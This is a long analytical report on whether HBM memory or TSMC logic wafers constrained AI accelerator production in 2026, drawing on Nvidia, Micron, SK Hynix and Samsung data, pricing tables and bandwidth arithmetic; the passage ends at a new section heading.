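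In a summary published on 8 May 2026, two months after SemiAnalysis's article, Epoch AI still expected the memory bottleneck to continue through 2027 and the logic bottleneck to become more serious "over the next few years". Chiam and colleagues, however, thought logic was already the dominant bottleneck. Epoch AI had no component data for 2026 to support its view, and SemiAnalysis relied on its own private forecasts.

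### What Nvidia said and shipped in 2026

Nvidia buys more of both inputs than any other accelerator company, so it should know which one it runs out of first. In November 2025, Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked which of power, financing, memory or chip factories could hold the company back most. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered that all of them were constraints at this scale and that all were solvable, according to a summary by VectorShift (2025). When asked a similar question about power, land, memory and wafers in August 2026, Nvidia replied that the whole supply chain was under strain and that every part had to expand together, according to the summary in Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

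These answers could be honest, since Nvidia would say the same thing if its suppliers had planned their output to match. But Nvidia is also negotiating with three memory makers and TSMC, and it has little to gain from announcing which of them it needs most.

Two articles on Nvidia's August call describe the bottleneck differently. Manufacturing Dive writes that Nvidia expected its "supply-demand gap" to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. CIO Dive writes that memory supply would be the bottleneck over that period. Manufacturing Dive's wording, which could include wafers, packaging or anything else Nvidia buys, is probably closer to what the company meant, because Nvidia would not rank its constraints on the same call.

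Nvidia was more definite about the price of memory. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said that prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* reports that Nvidia forecast that memory prices would reduce its gross margin from 75 percent in the July quarter to 71.5 percent in the January quarter. That drop of 3.5 percentage points equals about $4.5 billion on the $130 billion of revenue that Nvidia later forecast for the January quarter.

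The fall in Nvidia's margins shows that memory was expensive in 2026, but not that Nvidia had unused processor dies for lack of memory. Nvidia could afford the extra cost, which also covers the ordinary DRAM it buys for its Vera processors. The price of that DRAM had risen much faster than the contract price of HBM.

Nvidia's November results give a better idea of what it was able to ship. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, compared with its forecast of $108 billion. Data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of volume shipments, according to Eastmoney's translation of the earnings call.

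| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast revenue growth, fiscal 2028 | 70% | about 75% |
| Purchase commitments | $279 billion | $390 billion |
| Forecast gross margin, January quarter | 71.5% | 71 to 72% |

The change in Nvidia's growth forecast is the most useful line of the table. In August, Nvidia described its 70 percent forecast as supply constrained, which Morningstar took to mean that revenue could be higher if suppliers expanded faster. Three months later, Nvidia raised the forecast to 75 percent, partly because of greater support from its suppliers. Revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and the forecast for the fourth add up to about $424 billion, so the new forecast implies about $740 billion in fiscal 2028, compared with close to $700 billion in August. More supply apparently raised expected sales, which is what would happen if supply was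 the limit.

Rental prices make it clear that a lack of customers was not holding back production. Kress said that customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper, an older GPU generation than Blackwell, were paying up to twice the original price, and that B300 rental prices had risen by more than 60 percent since launch. Parts were not the only limit on some sales, however, because some customers lacked finished data centres or money, and Nvidia said it considered both when deciding who got its chips.

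It is harder to work out which suppliers provided the additional support. Nvidia said in November that it had brought in more suppliers of package substrates and advanced packaging, which fits C.C. Wei's complaint in July that TSMC was short of packaging capacity. Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $119 billion at the end of the April quarter to $390 billion six months later, but that rise doesn't identify the suppliers either. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade, so longer contracts and higher prices can increase the total, as well as larger orders.

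### Whether HBM4 delayed Rubin

A shortage of fast HBM4 should have hurt Rubin most. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought that Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung in reaching Nvidia's target speed, yet Micron announced volume shipments for Rubin that same month. Both can be true, since a company can ship in volume even if fewer of its stacks than it would like reach the highest speed.

By November, Nvidia was calling Rubin the fastest product ramp in its history. Rubin's sales of nearly $20 billion in one quarter would be hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of HBM4, but not with a moderate one. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that Nvidia did not disclose the number of systems shipped or their average price, and the sales could have been $25 billion with more HBM4, or with more N3. Kerravala adds that cloud companies brought Rubin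 systems into service in about a month, half the time that the first Blackwell systems needed, but installation speed is weak evidence of how many chips were available.

Rubin also still accounted for less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, much less than Blackwell. Chiam and colleagues had forecast this and attributed it to the greater maturity of Blackwell and its supply chain, so a shortage of N3 or HBM4 need not have been the cause.

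A rough comparison of growth rates suggests that HBM did not keep Nvidia from growing quickly. Micron forecast in December 2025 that the HBM market would grow by about 40 percent a year until 2028. C.J. Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, calculated that this implied a market of roughly $50 billion in 2026, and Mehrotra left the forecast unchanged in March. Yet Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October, even though Nvidia already had three-quarters of the HBM at the start of 2026 and had little room to increase its share. Either memory makers produced more HBM than Micron had expected, or Nvidia earned much more revenue per gigabyte, from higher prices and from the processors and networking it sells with its GPUs. Probably both happened. The comparison doesn't rule out an HBM shortage, but anyone who argues that HBM capped Nvidia's growth in 2026 has to explain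 why Nvidia's revenue grew so much faster than Micron's forecast for the HBM market.

The evidence slightly favours N3 as the tighter limit in 2026. Google asked for more wafers and couldn't get them, and TSMC's N3 lines were full all year. But SemiAnalysis is the source of both the Google story and the ranking, and the offers to pay for SK Hynix's lines are equally specific evidence of a memory shortage, so HBM could still have been the tighter limit.

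### Micron and "half to two-thirds" of demand

Articles about the memory shortage often repeat that Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand, and the figure does come from the company. On Micron's call of 18 March 2026, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked whether some customers were still getting about 70 percent of what they wanted. According to the MarketBeat transcript, Mehrotra replied that Micron could still fulfil "only 50% to 2/3 of their demand in the medium term", as it had said on its previous call.

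On the previous call, in December 2025, Micron's wording was about 50 percent to two-thirds of demand "from several key customers", according to *Primary documents*, a web page that collects quotations from Micron's management. The later version leaves out "from several key customers", and so do many people who repeat it. Micron was describing some large customers over the medium term, not the whole market in 2026.

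It also did not describe HBM in particular, since Moore's question was part of an exchange about how Micron divides its memory between data centres, PCs and phones. An accelerator maker may have received all the HBM in its contract while a cloud company got half of the server memory it wanted. SiliconANGLE (2025) does report that Mehrotra said in December that HBM supply would fall "substantially short" of demand until 2028, but it gives no figure for the gap.

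Micron's customers may also ask for more than they need, as TSMC suspects its own customers do. Suppose a company needs 100 units but asks for 150 because it expects to get only two-thirds of its order. If it gets 100, it has all it needs, yet Micron can truthfully say that it met only two-thirds of demand. Nobody outside these negotiations knows how common this is.

Micron's contracts are better evidence than its percentages. By June 2026 it had signed 16 agreements that oblige customers to buy set volumes, mostly until the end of 2030, according to AllMind AI's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. Together they covered about 20 percent of Micron's DRAM volume over the period. Four of the customers were very large, and Fortune (2026) identifies them as cloud companies. A customer that expected plenty of memory in 2028 would have little reason to sign. But the largest contracts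 cap the price of existing products at its level in the second quarter of 2026, so the customers were buying protection against higher prices as well as a secure supply. The contracts cover ordinary DRAM and flash storage, so it is unclear how much of the urgency was about HBM.

Mehrotra said in March that a lack of DRAM and flash memory was constraining sales of both AI and traditional servers. Even after TSMC finishes an accelerator with all its HBM in place, a shortage of ordinary memory can still delay the server it goes into. If this happened often, ordinary memory would have limited the number of working AI systems even in months when HBM did not limit the number of chips.

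### China after the December 2024 controls

China is a clearer case because the US cut off one input on a known date. In December 2024, US controls banned the sale of separate HBM stacks to China. A Chinese designer such as Huawei could then have processor dies ready but no legal way to buy foreign HBM for them. Outside China, scarce HBM mostly went to buyers who had ordered early.

The ban did not limit production immediately because Chinese companies had bought so much HBM beforehand. Epoch AI thinks Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in December 2024, enough for 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, the number on a Rubin. Those stacks would last until early 2027 if Chinese companies built 400,000 such accelerators a year, but would have run out in early 2026 at 800,000 a year. These production rates are only illustrations, but they show that HBM could go from plentiful to limiting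 production within months, with no new ban and no change in the supply of processor dies.

Some HBM also got around the ban, because the rules still allowed companies to ship chips with HBM attached if the chips' computing performance stayed below a limit. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2025 that a network involving CoAsia Electronics, Faraday and the packaging company SPIL was sending such packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory and reuse it. This is unusually good evidence that memory was a binding constraint, since someone who buys a whole package and strips out the HBM wants memory far more than another processor.

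Chinese companies were trying to replace the imports. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, had stockpiled manufacturing tools, and SemiAnalysis expected it to have as much capacity for TSV processing as Micron by the end of 2025. But CXMT's first product was to be an 8-high stack of HBM2, a standard several generations behind the HBM3E that Micron was selling, so each stack would hold less and run more slowly than Micron's.

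Huawei had its own HBM project, in which XMC made the memory wafers and SJSemi stacked them. In August 2025 the project was still at research and development scale. XMC and SJSemi were both on the US Entity List, which restricted their access to equipment with American components, so the controls that stopped Huawei from buying HBM also made it harder for its partners to produce it.

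## Why HBM output did not rise faster

HBM output grew in 2026. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) gives an estimate of $54.6 billion for the year's HBM market, up 58 percent. In January, analysts expected average HBM prices to rise by 1 percent at SK Hynix, 8 percent at Samsung and 22 percent at Micron, according to S&P Global. If both estimates are about right, the makers shipped roughly 30 to 55 percent more HBM than in 2025. To ship much more, they would have needed factories they had not built. During 2026 they also lost much of their incentive to move wafers from DDR5 to HBM.

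### Full buildings

SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung's memory business all lost money in 2023, the year they would have had to start building a new plant for it to add much output in 2026. They were cautious about building that year, as memory makers had long been. Patel and colleagues explain that a memory factory costs billions of dollars before it brings in any revenue, so in a slump its owner keeps running wafers as long as the price covers the cash cost of making them. That pushes prices down further. Even so, the share of capacity in use can fall from about 95 percent in a boom to 50 percent in a bad slump.

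After the boom of 1993 and 1994, chipmakers announced about 50 new plants in 1995 and 1996, DRAM prices fell by more than 60 percent, and many companies left the business. More than 20 companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, but only three or four sizable ones remain. After another slump in 2018 and 2019, these companies preferred upgrading existing lines to newer processes over constructing new buildings, but each new process now adds fewer bits per dollar than it used to. They had little empty cleanroom space when AI demand arrived. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that a lack of cleanroom space was holding back the memory makers, just as it was TSMC.

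A memory company with no empty floor space can make more HBM only by converting DDR5 lines. Most of the front-end tools can stay, but the company has to add TSV, bumping and bonding machines, and it may have to remove other equipment to make room for them.

### Reaching Nvidia's speed

Nvidia could not use a supplier's HBM4 stacks until it had qualified, or approved, that supplier's product. The supplier sends samples, and the customer tests them in its own package for speed, heat and power. If they fail, the supplier changes its process and submits new samples. According to TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM*, Samsung adjusted its HBM3E process and sent new samples before a major customer approved the product in 2025.

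HBM4 was a harder test because Nvidia set its suppliers a target of around 11 gigabits a second per connection, well above the industry standard. Public accounts of how the suppliers performed come from the suppliers themselves and the press, not from Nvidia.

Samsung made the biggest recovery. It announced mass production and the first shipments of HBM4 in mid-February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Is More Expensive"...Nvidia Activates Two-Track HBM4 Strategy*. Its HBM4 revenue passed $1 billion within four months, according to Kim. Parameter, citing the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, puts Samsung's price at about $700 a stack. At that price, $1 billion buys 1.4 million stacks, enough for about 180,000 Rubins. Dong's *三星HBM4报价为HBM3E三倍，押注AI算力军备竞赛重塑定价权* cites a Maeil Business report in which industry sources said that by October Samsung's HBM4 was running steadily at 11.7 gigabits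 a second and peaking at 13. At 11.7, eight stacks would deliver 24 terabytes a second, 9 percent more than Rubin's specification. But Samsung was negotiating prices that month, and speed was its main argument for charging more.

SK Hynix kept the largest share of Nvidia's orders. In February The Asia Business Daily expected it to supply a mid-50s percentage of HBM4 by volume. Hart relays a UBS projection of about 70 percent for Rubin, and also reports SK Hynix's statement that its HBM4 yields were close to those of HBM3E. The Asia Business Daily describes Nvidia as buying both the fastest memory at a high price and a cheaper grade. If Nvidia accepts a slower grade for some products, stacks that miss the top speed still count as supply, so the speed target reduces output less than it otherwise would.

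Chiam and colleagues judged that Micron was behind the other two on speed in March, though it began volume shipments for Rubin that month and later said its yields were ahead of plan. All three got HBM4 into production, but none has published the share of its stacks that reach the speed Nvidia requires, so outsiders cannot tell how much the target reduced output.

### Wafers or stacking lines

HBM output may have been limited by a shortage of the lines that turn DRAM wafers into stacks, rather than a shortage of wafers. The memory makers had plenty of DRAM wafers in 2026, since nearly four-fifths of them still went to ordinary memory. If the stacking lines were the limit, more wafers would only have produced more DDR5.

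Figures that TrendForce presented in Seoul on 18 November put Samsung's TSV capacity at 180,000 wafers a month (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). The industry estimate of Samsung's HBM wafer starts is the same. If both numbers are right, Samsung's TSV lines were full. But the numbers may match only because analysts who can't see Samsung's HBM wafer starts used its TSV capacity instead.

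| | Share of HBM shipments, 2026 | Share, 2027 (forecast) | TSV capacity, wafers a month | TSV capacity, end of 2027 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Hynix | 47% | 39% | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Samsung | 32% | 40% | 180,000 | 280,000 |
| Micron | 20% | 21% | not given | not given |

*삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (Kwon, 2026) cites the shares from Counterpoint Research. Together with TrendForce's capacity figures, they suggest that Samsung shipped about a quarter less HBM than SK Hynix per wafer of TSV capacity. This estimate is rough because the shares cover the whole year, while the capacity figures probably describe the end of it. Samsung may have had worse yields, or its lines may not have been full after all. Either way, it could have shipped more HBM without new wafers or tools.

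The main reply to the stacking argument is that the makers choose how many stacking lines to have. TrendForce expects the combined TSV capacity of Samsung and SK Hynix to rise 42 percent by the end of 2027, from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month. In June, it forecast that HBM's share of DRAM wafers would rise from 22 to 30 percent over the same period. If total DRAM wafers grow by 7 percent, the number of HBM wafers would grow by 46 percent. The closeness of the two growth rates suggests that a maker decides how many wafers to take from DDR5, then buys the TSV tools to process them.

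SK Hynix's reported behaviour in mid-2026 also suggests that stacking was not the only limit. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) describes reports in South Korea that the company was slowing the conversion of lines to HBM4 and moving capacity to ordinary DRAM. A company that wanted all the HBM it could stack would not do that, but the shift would make sense if SK Hynix had a better use for the wafers.

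Wafer capacity and through-silicon via (TSV) tools both limited HBM output, but over different periods. Samsung would very likely have used an extra DRAM wafer in the spring of 2026 for DDR5, because it lacked the TSV tools to make more HBM, so calling the short-term limit a "wafer shortage" is misleading. The term is fair over a longer period. If Samsung had planned in 2023 for cleanroom space for another 100,000 wafers a month, it would have had room to make more of both products and would have bought the TSV tools to match.

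A shortage of CoWoS packaging doesn't reduce the number of HBM stacks that memory companies can make. TrendForce expects CoWoS-type packaging capacity to grow 83 percent, from 150,000 to 275,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2027, and Sean concludes that memory will limit production more than packaging will. The growth rates alone don't establish this, because CoWoS and DRAM wafers hold quite different amounts of product and the starting capacity of each also matters.

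CoWoS packaging and HBM seem to have been roughly matched in 2026. Bajarin's estimate for that year implies around 1.3 million CoWoS wafers, or 15.6 million packages at 12 Rubin-sized packages per wafer. SemiAnalysis's figure for HBM demand, 35 billion gigabits, is enough for 15.2 million Rubins. Real production is a mixture of chips, many of them smaller, so the second digit of these totals is unreliable. But if the two were roughly matched and packaging then grows twice as fast as TSV capacity, Sean's conclusion is probably right for 2027.

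### Server memory becomes the better business

Nvidia opened talks on annual HBM prices for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power than memory companies. Samsung had just become a serious competitor, and all three makers wanted to fill their production lines. The early prices for HBM3E came out well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce. Later orders pushed HBM3E prices back up somewhat, but DDR5 prices rose far more.

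The trade ratio shows when this began to matter:

HBM revenue per wafer ÷ DDR5 revenue per wafer = (HBM price per bit ÷ DDR5 price per bit) ÷ trade ratio

At a trade ratio of three, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer. To earn the same profit, its price has to be somewhat higher still, to cover the cost of the extra processing.

The table gives a rough history of the two prices. Edaily put a 64 GB DDR5 server module at $1,200 to $1,300 in June 2026. Such a module normally carries 80 GB of DRAM, including the extra for error correction, so the price is about $1.95 a gigabit. Earlier prices in the table are calculated backwards from that figure using TrendForce's quarterly price changes for ordinary DRAM. The comparison price for HBM is $1.67 a gigabit, TrendForce's average for 2026.

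| Quarter | DDR5, per gigabit | HBM price relative to DDR5 | HBM revenue per wafer relative to DDR5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | $0.42 | 4.0 times | 132% |
| Q4 2025 | $0.62 | 2.7 times | 89% |
| Q1 2026 | $1.22 | 1.4 times | 46% |
| Q2 2026 | $1.95 | 0.9 times | 29% |

TrendForce, which made its own estimate from die sizes, yields and prices, dates the crossover to the first quarter of 2026. The table puts it a little earlier because it applies the 2026 HBM price to 2025, when HBM cost more. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) also fits the last row, since it describes HBM as selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM. Edaily's price for the server module a year earlier, around $500, doesn't fit. It is nearly twice what the table implies, and at that price DDR5 would already have been the better use of a wafer in mid-2025. That contradicts nearly everything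 else published about HBM at the time, so the $500 is probably too high or a different kind of price.

In October 2025, TrendForce forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026. By then the makers had sold much of their HBM for the year, and they kept delivering it. But they no longer had an incentive to make more unless a customer paid enough to cover the profit they would give up on ordinary DRAM, as TrendForce noted in August.

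In September, TrendForce relayed a Seoul Economic Daily report that a 36 GB stack of HBM3E cost $2,100 on the spot market, four to five times its price under long-term contracts. That is $7.30 a gigabit, more than the $5.60 to $6.10 that HBM needed at June's DDR5 prices to match the revenue from a wafer of server memory. The spot price would therefore have justified converting a line to HBM. The spot market for HBM must be tiny, and my guess is that some of the demand could come from Chinese companies that can't buy legally, but buyers who pay four times the contract price are short of HBM whatever the reason.

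Nvidia had its own reason not to push memory makers to convert everything to HBM, because it was also short of the low-power memory used alongside its Vera processors. TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026) estimates that major suppliers could meet only about 60 percent of Nvidia's needs for this memory. Moving wafers from it to HBM would have helped Nvidia build GPUs but made it harder to build the computers they go into.

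### The 2027 contracts

In June, memory makers were seeking 2027 price increases large enough for HBM to earn as much revenue per wafer as ordinary DRAM, but the talks had stalled. They were still unresolved in mid-August, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026).

Forecasts for HBM prices in 2027 varied widely. Money Today (2026) reported in late August that Goldman Sachs expected the average price to rise 44 percent, to $17 a gigabyte, or about $2.10 a gigabit. UBS expected a 79 percent rise. TrendForce's forecasts were the highest, at 121 percent in September and 122 percent in November.

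Reports of actual contract prices also disagree, especially for SK Hynix. After an industry event in August, analysts at investment bank Cantor reported prices per gigabit of $4 for Nvidia, $4.50 for Broadcom and $5 for AMD, according to Park (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. Market talk had previously put the price in the upper $2 range. But in October Kwon wrote that SK Hynix was renegotiating, and that the price of part of its HBM4 had risen only to the low $3s. The two accounts may cover different customers or volumes. For Samsung, Kwon quotes a Eugene Investment & Securities analyst who estimated HBM4 contract prices at around $4 to the high $4s.

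On its third-quarter earnings call, SK Hynix said it had agreed 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers. Samsung said on its own call that it had sold out for the year at its target prices and that customers kept asking for more, according to Kwon (2026), in *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점*.

Even so, HBM probably won't match server memory in revenue per wafer in 2027. At TrendForce's forecast average of $3.70 a gigabit, an HBM wafer would earn 60 to 65 percent of what a DDR5 wafer earned at June's prices. If server module prices then rose as TrendForce forecast for ordinary DRAM in the second half of 2026, that share would fall to about half. The makers still signed, perhaps because they preferred a price that holds for a year to a higher one that could collapse, and because Nvidia and Google are customers that a memory company would want to keep through the next slump.

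### The 121 percent rise

*내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (Park, 2026) reported on 29 September that TrendForce expected the average price of all HBM, old and new generations together, to rise 121 percent in 2027. In October, Hart mistakenly reported that percentage as the rise in HBM4 contract prices, crediting the Korea Economic Daily. Hart also reported that the price of a 36 GB stack would go from about $600 to about $1,300.

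The dollar figures hold up better. A 36 GB stack contains 288 gigabits, so they can be compared with the other reports.

| HBM4 price | Per gigabit | Per 36 GB stack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SK Hynix to Nvidia, 2026 (Parameter) | about $1.90 | mid-$500s |
| TrendForce, 2026 | at least $2.05 | at least $590 |
| Hart, 2026 | $2.08 | $600 |
| Samsung, 2026 (Parameter) | about $2.40 | about $700 |
| TrendForce, 2027 | $3 to $5.50 | $860 to $1,580 |
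| Samsung, 2027 (Kwon) | $4 to high $4s | $1,150 to $1,400 |
| Hart, 2027 | $4.51 | $1,300 |

The $600 price is a good figure for 2026, and $1,300 is believable for Samsung in 2027 but high for SK Hynix if the low $3s are right. The rise from $600 to $1,300 is 117 percent, not 121, which also suggests that the percentage and the prices came from different sources.

TrendForce gives customers' shift to HBM4, which is more expensive, as one cause of the 121 percent rise in the average price, but the effect is small. TrendForce expects HBM4 to grow from 31 percent of shipments in 2026 to 51 percent in 2027. If HBM4 costs $2.05 and the overall average is $1.67, everything else averages about $1.50, which is also the price Dong gives for HBM3E. At those prices, raising HBM4's share to 51 percent lifts the average to $1.78, or 7 percent. HBM4E will add a bit more, but nearly all the rest has to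 come from higher prices for the same memory.

The shift is larger for Samsung alone. Edaily's *삼성전자, 내년 HBM 가격 2배 뛴다…D램 공급 부족 장기화* (2026) reports a forecast that HBM4 will rise from 40 to 80 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2027, while the company's average HBM price more than doubles.

### Customers who offered to pay for factories

Epoch AI cites reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines as a sign of the shortage. These offers were unusual because chip buyers don't normally pay for their suppliers' equipment.

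SK Hynix had little need for the money. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, around 65 percent more than in the whole of the previous decade. The customers were presumably trying to secure priority for supply. SK Hynix couldn't easily switch a line funded by one customer to DDR5 when DDR5 pays better, which would make the offer less attractive. In any case, the money could not have increased HBM output in 2026, because more lithography machines would have needed cleanroom space that wasn't available.

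Customers can also encourage memory companies to build capacity by placing long-term orders, without having to own any equipment. These orders remove much of the risk that ruined many memory companies in the 1990s. Nvidia's purchase commitments grew by $111 billion in the three months to October 2026, and Sean reports that the finance chief's written commentary attributes the increase mainly to multi-year purchases of memory.

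### What dear memory did to the cost of chips

HBM was already the most expensive part of an AI accelerator before the 2027 prices. Epoch AI estimates how the four large US designers split their component spending.

| Component | Q1 2024 | Q4 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Substrate, power delivery and other parts | 15% | 10% |

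The ranges in brackets show how much HBM's share varies when only the cost of HBM is uncertain. Epoch AI also gives a wider range, which sets HBM's cost at one extreme and every other cost at the opposite extreme. This wider range is 42 to 62 percent for early 2024 and 54 to 73 percent for late 2025. The share very likely rose between those dates. Because the two ranges overlap, it might not have, but that would require an unlikely combination of errors in opposite directions.

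The four companies' spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, according to DigitalToday. Higher prices for the same memory can't explain much of the increase, since HBM prices did not rise sharply until the 2027 contracts.

Price will matter much more in 2027. The eight stacks on a Rubin cost $4,800 at $600 a stack and $10,400 at $1,300. As an illustration, if the price of HBM rose by 121 percent from its late-2025 level and nothing else changed, HBM's share of component costs would rise from 63 to 79 percent. Epoch AI counts only the accelerator, not the ordinary memory, networking, cooling or buildings that a working data centre needs.

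By 2026, higher component prices were affecting the cloud companies' budgets. Epoch AI's analysis, as summarised by DigitalToday, connects these prices with Microsoft's outlook for capital spending and with Meta's decision to raise its own for 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage together will account for 47 percent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

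The 2027 figure is hard to believe. TrendForce expects total capital spending to rise 50 percent that year. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 for memory and $48 for everything else. Spending on processors, networking, power and buildings would therefore fall by about 9 percent, even though TrendForce's November forecast has AI chip shipments rising 54 percent that year. TrendForce's memory total may include purchases outside the cloud companies' capital budgets. The 47 percent figure for 2026 doesn't have this problem, but it is also somewhat doubtful because it comes from the same method.

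## Whether accelerators can be built with less HBM

The supply of HBM caps the number of accelerators only if each one needs a fixed amount, and designers have some freedom to use less. Many workloads can run with less memory capacity, but reducing a chip's bandwidth slows text generation almost in proportion. No other type of memory replaced HBM in the leading accelerators in 2026. The most promising way to save HBM was to use shorter stacks, which Nvidia was considering for its next GPU.

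### Why generating text takes so much bandwidth

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

To generate each new token, according to SemiAnalysis, the GPU reads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It also reads the KV cache, a record of the conversation so far, so that it doesn't have to reprocess every earlier token. The cache grows by one entry with each new token. The GPU does little arithmetic with each number it reads and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

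One reading of the weights can serve many users at once, but each user has a separate KV cache. If memory is the only limit,

time per token = (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ bandwidth

HBM capacity limits how many users a chip can serve at once, and bandwidth limits how fast it can serve them. Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB of HBM and 8 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Wccftech, so reading its whole memory takes 36 milliseconds. This limits each user to at most 28 tokens a second when the memory is full. Rubin has the same capacity but 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth, which Nvidia lowered from 22 TB/s in late 2026, so it can read its whole memory in 15 milliseconds.

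Prefill and conventional pre-training do much more arithmetic per byte read from memory than token generation does, so they depend less on memory bandwidth. Reinforcement learning, now an important part of training, depends heavily on bandwidth because the model has to generate the answers it learns from.

### The proposal to use ordinary DRAM

In the March 2026 interview, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis whether future accelerators could use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, so that each wafer would yield three to four times as many bits. The accelerators would be slower, but an AI agent that works alone for hours doesn't need to respond instantly, so Anthropic could offer a "Claude Slow".

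Dylan Patel's first answer was that customers wouldn't want accelerators with less HBM. He estimated that Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to a quarter or a fifth, on the same HBM chips, by running it at perhaps half the speed. He thought Anthropic didn't do this because nobody wants a slow model, and the most valuable jobs are urgent even when they take hours.

His second answer was about the edge of the chip, where all its connections to memory and to other chips have to fit. One HBM4 stack takes up about 13 mm of edge and has 2,048 data connections, each making about 10 billion transfers a second:

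2,048 bits × 10 billion ÷ 8 = 2.56 TB/s

DDR5 in the same space would have 64 or perhaps 128 connections at about 8 billion transfers a second:

64 bits × 8 billion ÷ 8 = 64 GB/s, or 128 GB/s with 128 connections

DDR5 provides 20 to 40 times less bandwidth than HBM. A designer can't make up the difference with 20 times as many DDR5 connections because the chip has no room for them. The largest die a lithography machine can print is 26 by 33 mm, and some of its edge has to connect to other chips. Patel concluded that designers should care about "bandwidth per wafer, not bits per wafer".

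To see how much the slower memory would reduce performance, suppose a model has 100 GB of weights and each user's cache takes 2 GB. The DDR5 chip below has 128 GB/s of bandwidth at each of the eight sites where Rubin has an HBM stack. It uses as many DRAM wafers as Rubin, so at a trade ratio of three it has 864 GB of memory.

| Chip | Users at once | Tokens a second, each user | Tokens a second, whole chip |
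| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubin, lightly loaded | 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Rubin, memory full | 94 | 67 | 6,300 |
| DDR5 chip, memory full | 382 | 1.2 | 450 |

The first two rows fit Patel's estimate for a slow mode. Filling Rubin's memory cuts each user's speed by a factor of 2.4 and raises total output by a factor of 3.9, so each token costs about a quarter as much.

The DDR5 chip holds four times as many users as a full Rubin but produces a fourteenth of the output. More memory would hardly help, because each additional user adds another 2 GB to read for every token. Even with unlimited capacity, the chip could not exceed about 510 tokens a second. Matching the output of one full Rubin would take 14 of these chips, with 14 times as many processor dies and DRAM wafers. This makes the DDR5 chip a very poor substitute when N3 wafers are scarce too.

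### Bandwidth per wafer

Micron's bandwidth figures of 256 GB/s for an HBM3E die and about 8 GB/s for a DDR5 die offer another check on Patel's argument. HBM3E has about 32 times the bandwidth per die and, because it needs three times the wafer area for the same capacity, about 11 times the bandwidth per wafer.

But a 12-high stack can't use all of that speed. Twelve dies at 256 GB/s would supply 3 TB/s, while each Blackwell Ultra stack delivers only about 1 TB/s, which four dies could supply. The dies share one set of connections to the processor, so extra layers add capacity but not bandwidth. DDR5 dies also share connections, so it is fairer to compare whole products, as the next table does. The DDR5 and LPDDR5 rows use approximate figures from Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), and the GDDR7 row uses Rubin CPX, an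 Nvidia accelerator discussed below.

| Memory | Bandwidth per GB | Wafer area per GB (DDR5 = 1) | Bandwidth per wafer (DDR5 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDR5 server module | 0.8 GB/s | 1 | 1 |
| LPDDR5 module | 3.2 GB/s | 1 (assumed) | 4 |
| HBM3E in Blackwell Ultra | 28 GB/s | 3 | 12 |
| GDDR7 in Rubin CPX | 16 GB/s | 1 (assumed) | 20 |
| HBM4 in Rubin | 67 GB/s | 3 to 4 | 21 to 28 |

Patel is clearly right about DDR5, but his case is much weaker against GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, which comes close to HBM4 in bandwidth per wafer and seems to beat HBM3E. The figure of 20 for GDDR7 is probably too high, because fast graphics memory tends to need more area per bit than DDR5. The stronger objection to GDDR7 is that a chip has limited edge space for memory connections, and GDDR7 delivers much less bandwidth through that space than HBM. Rubin CPX, which uses GDDR7, gets only about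 a tenth of Rubin's bandwidth.

### When slower memory is good enough

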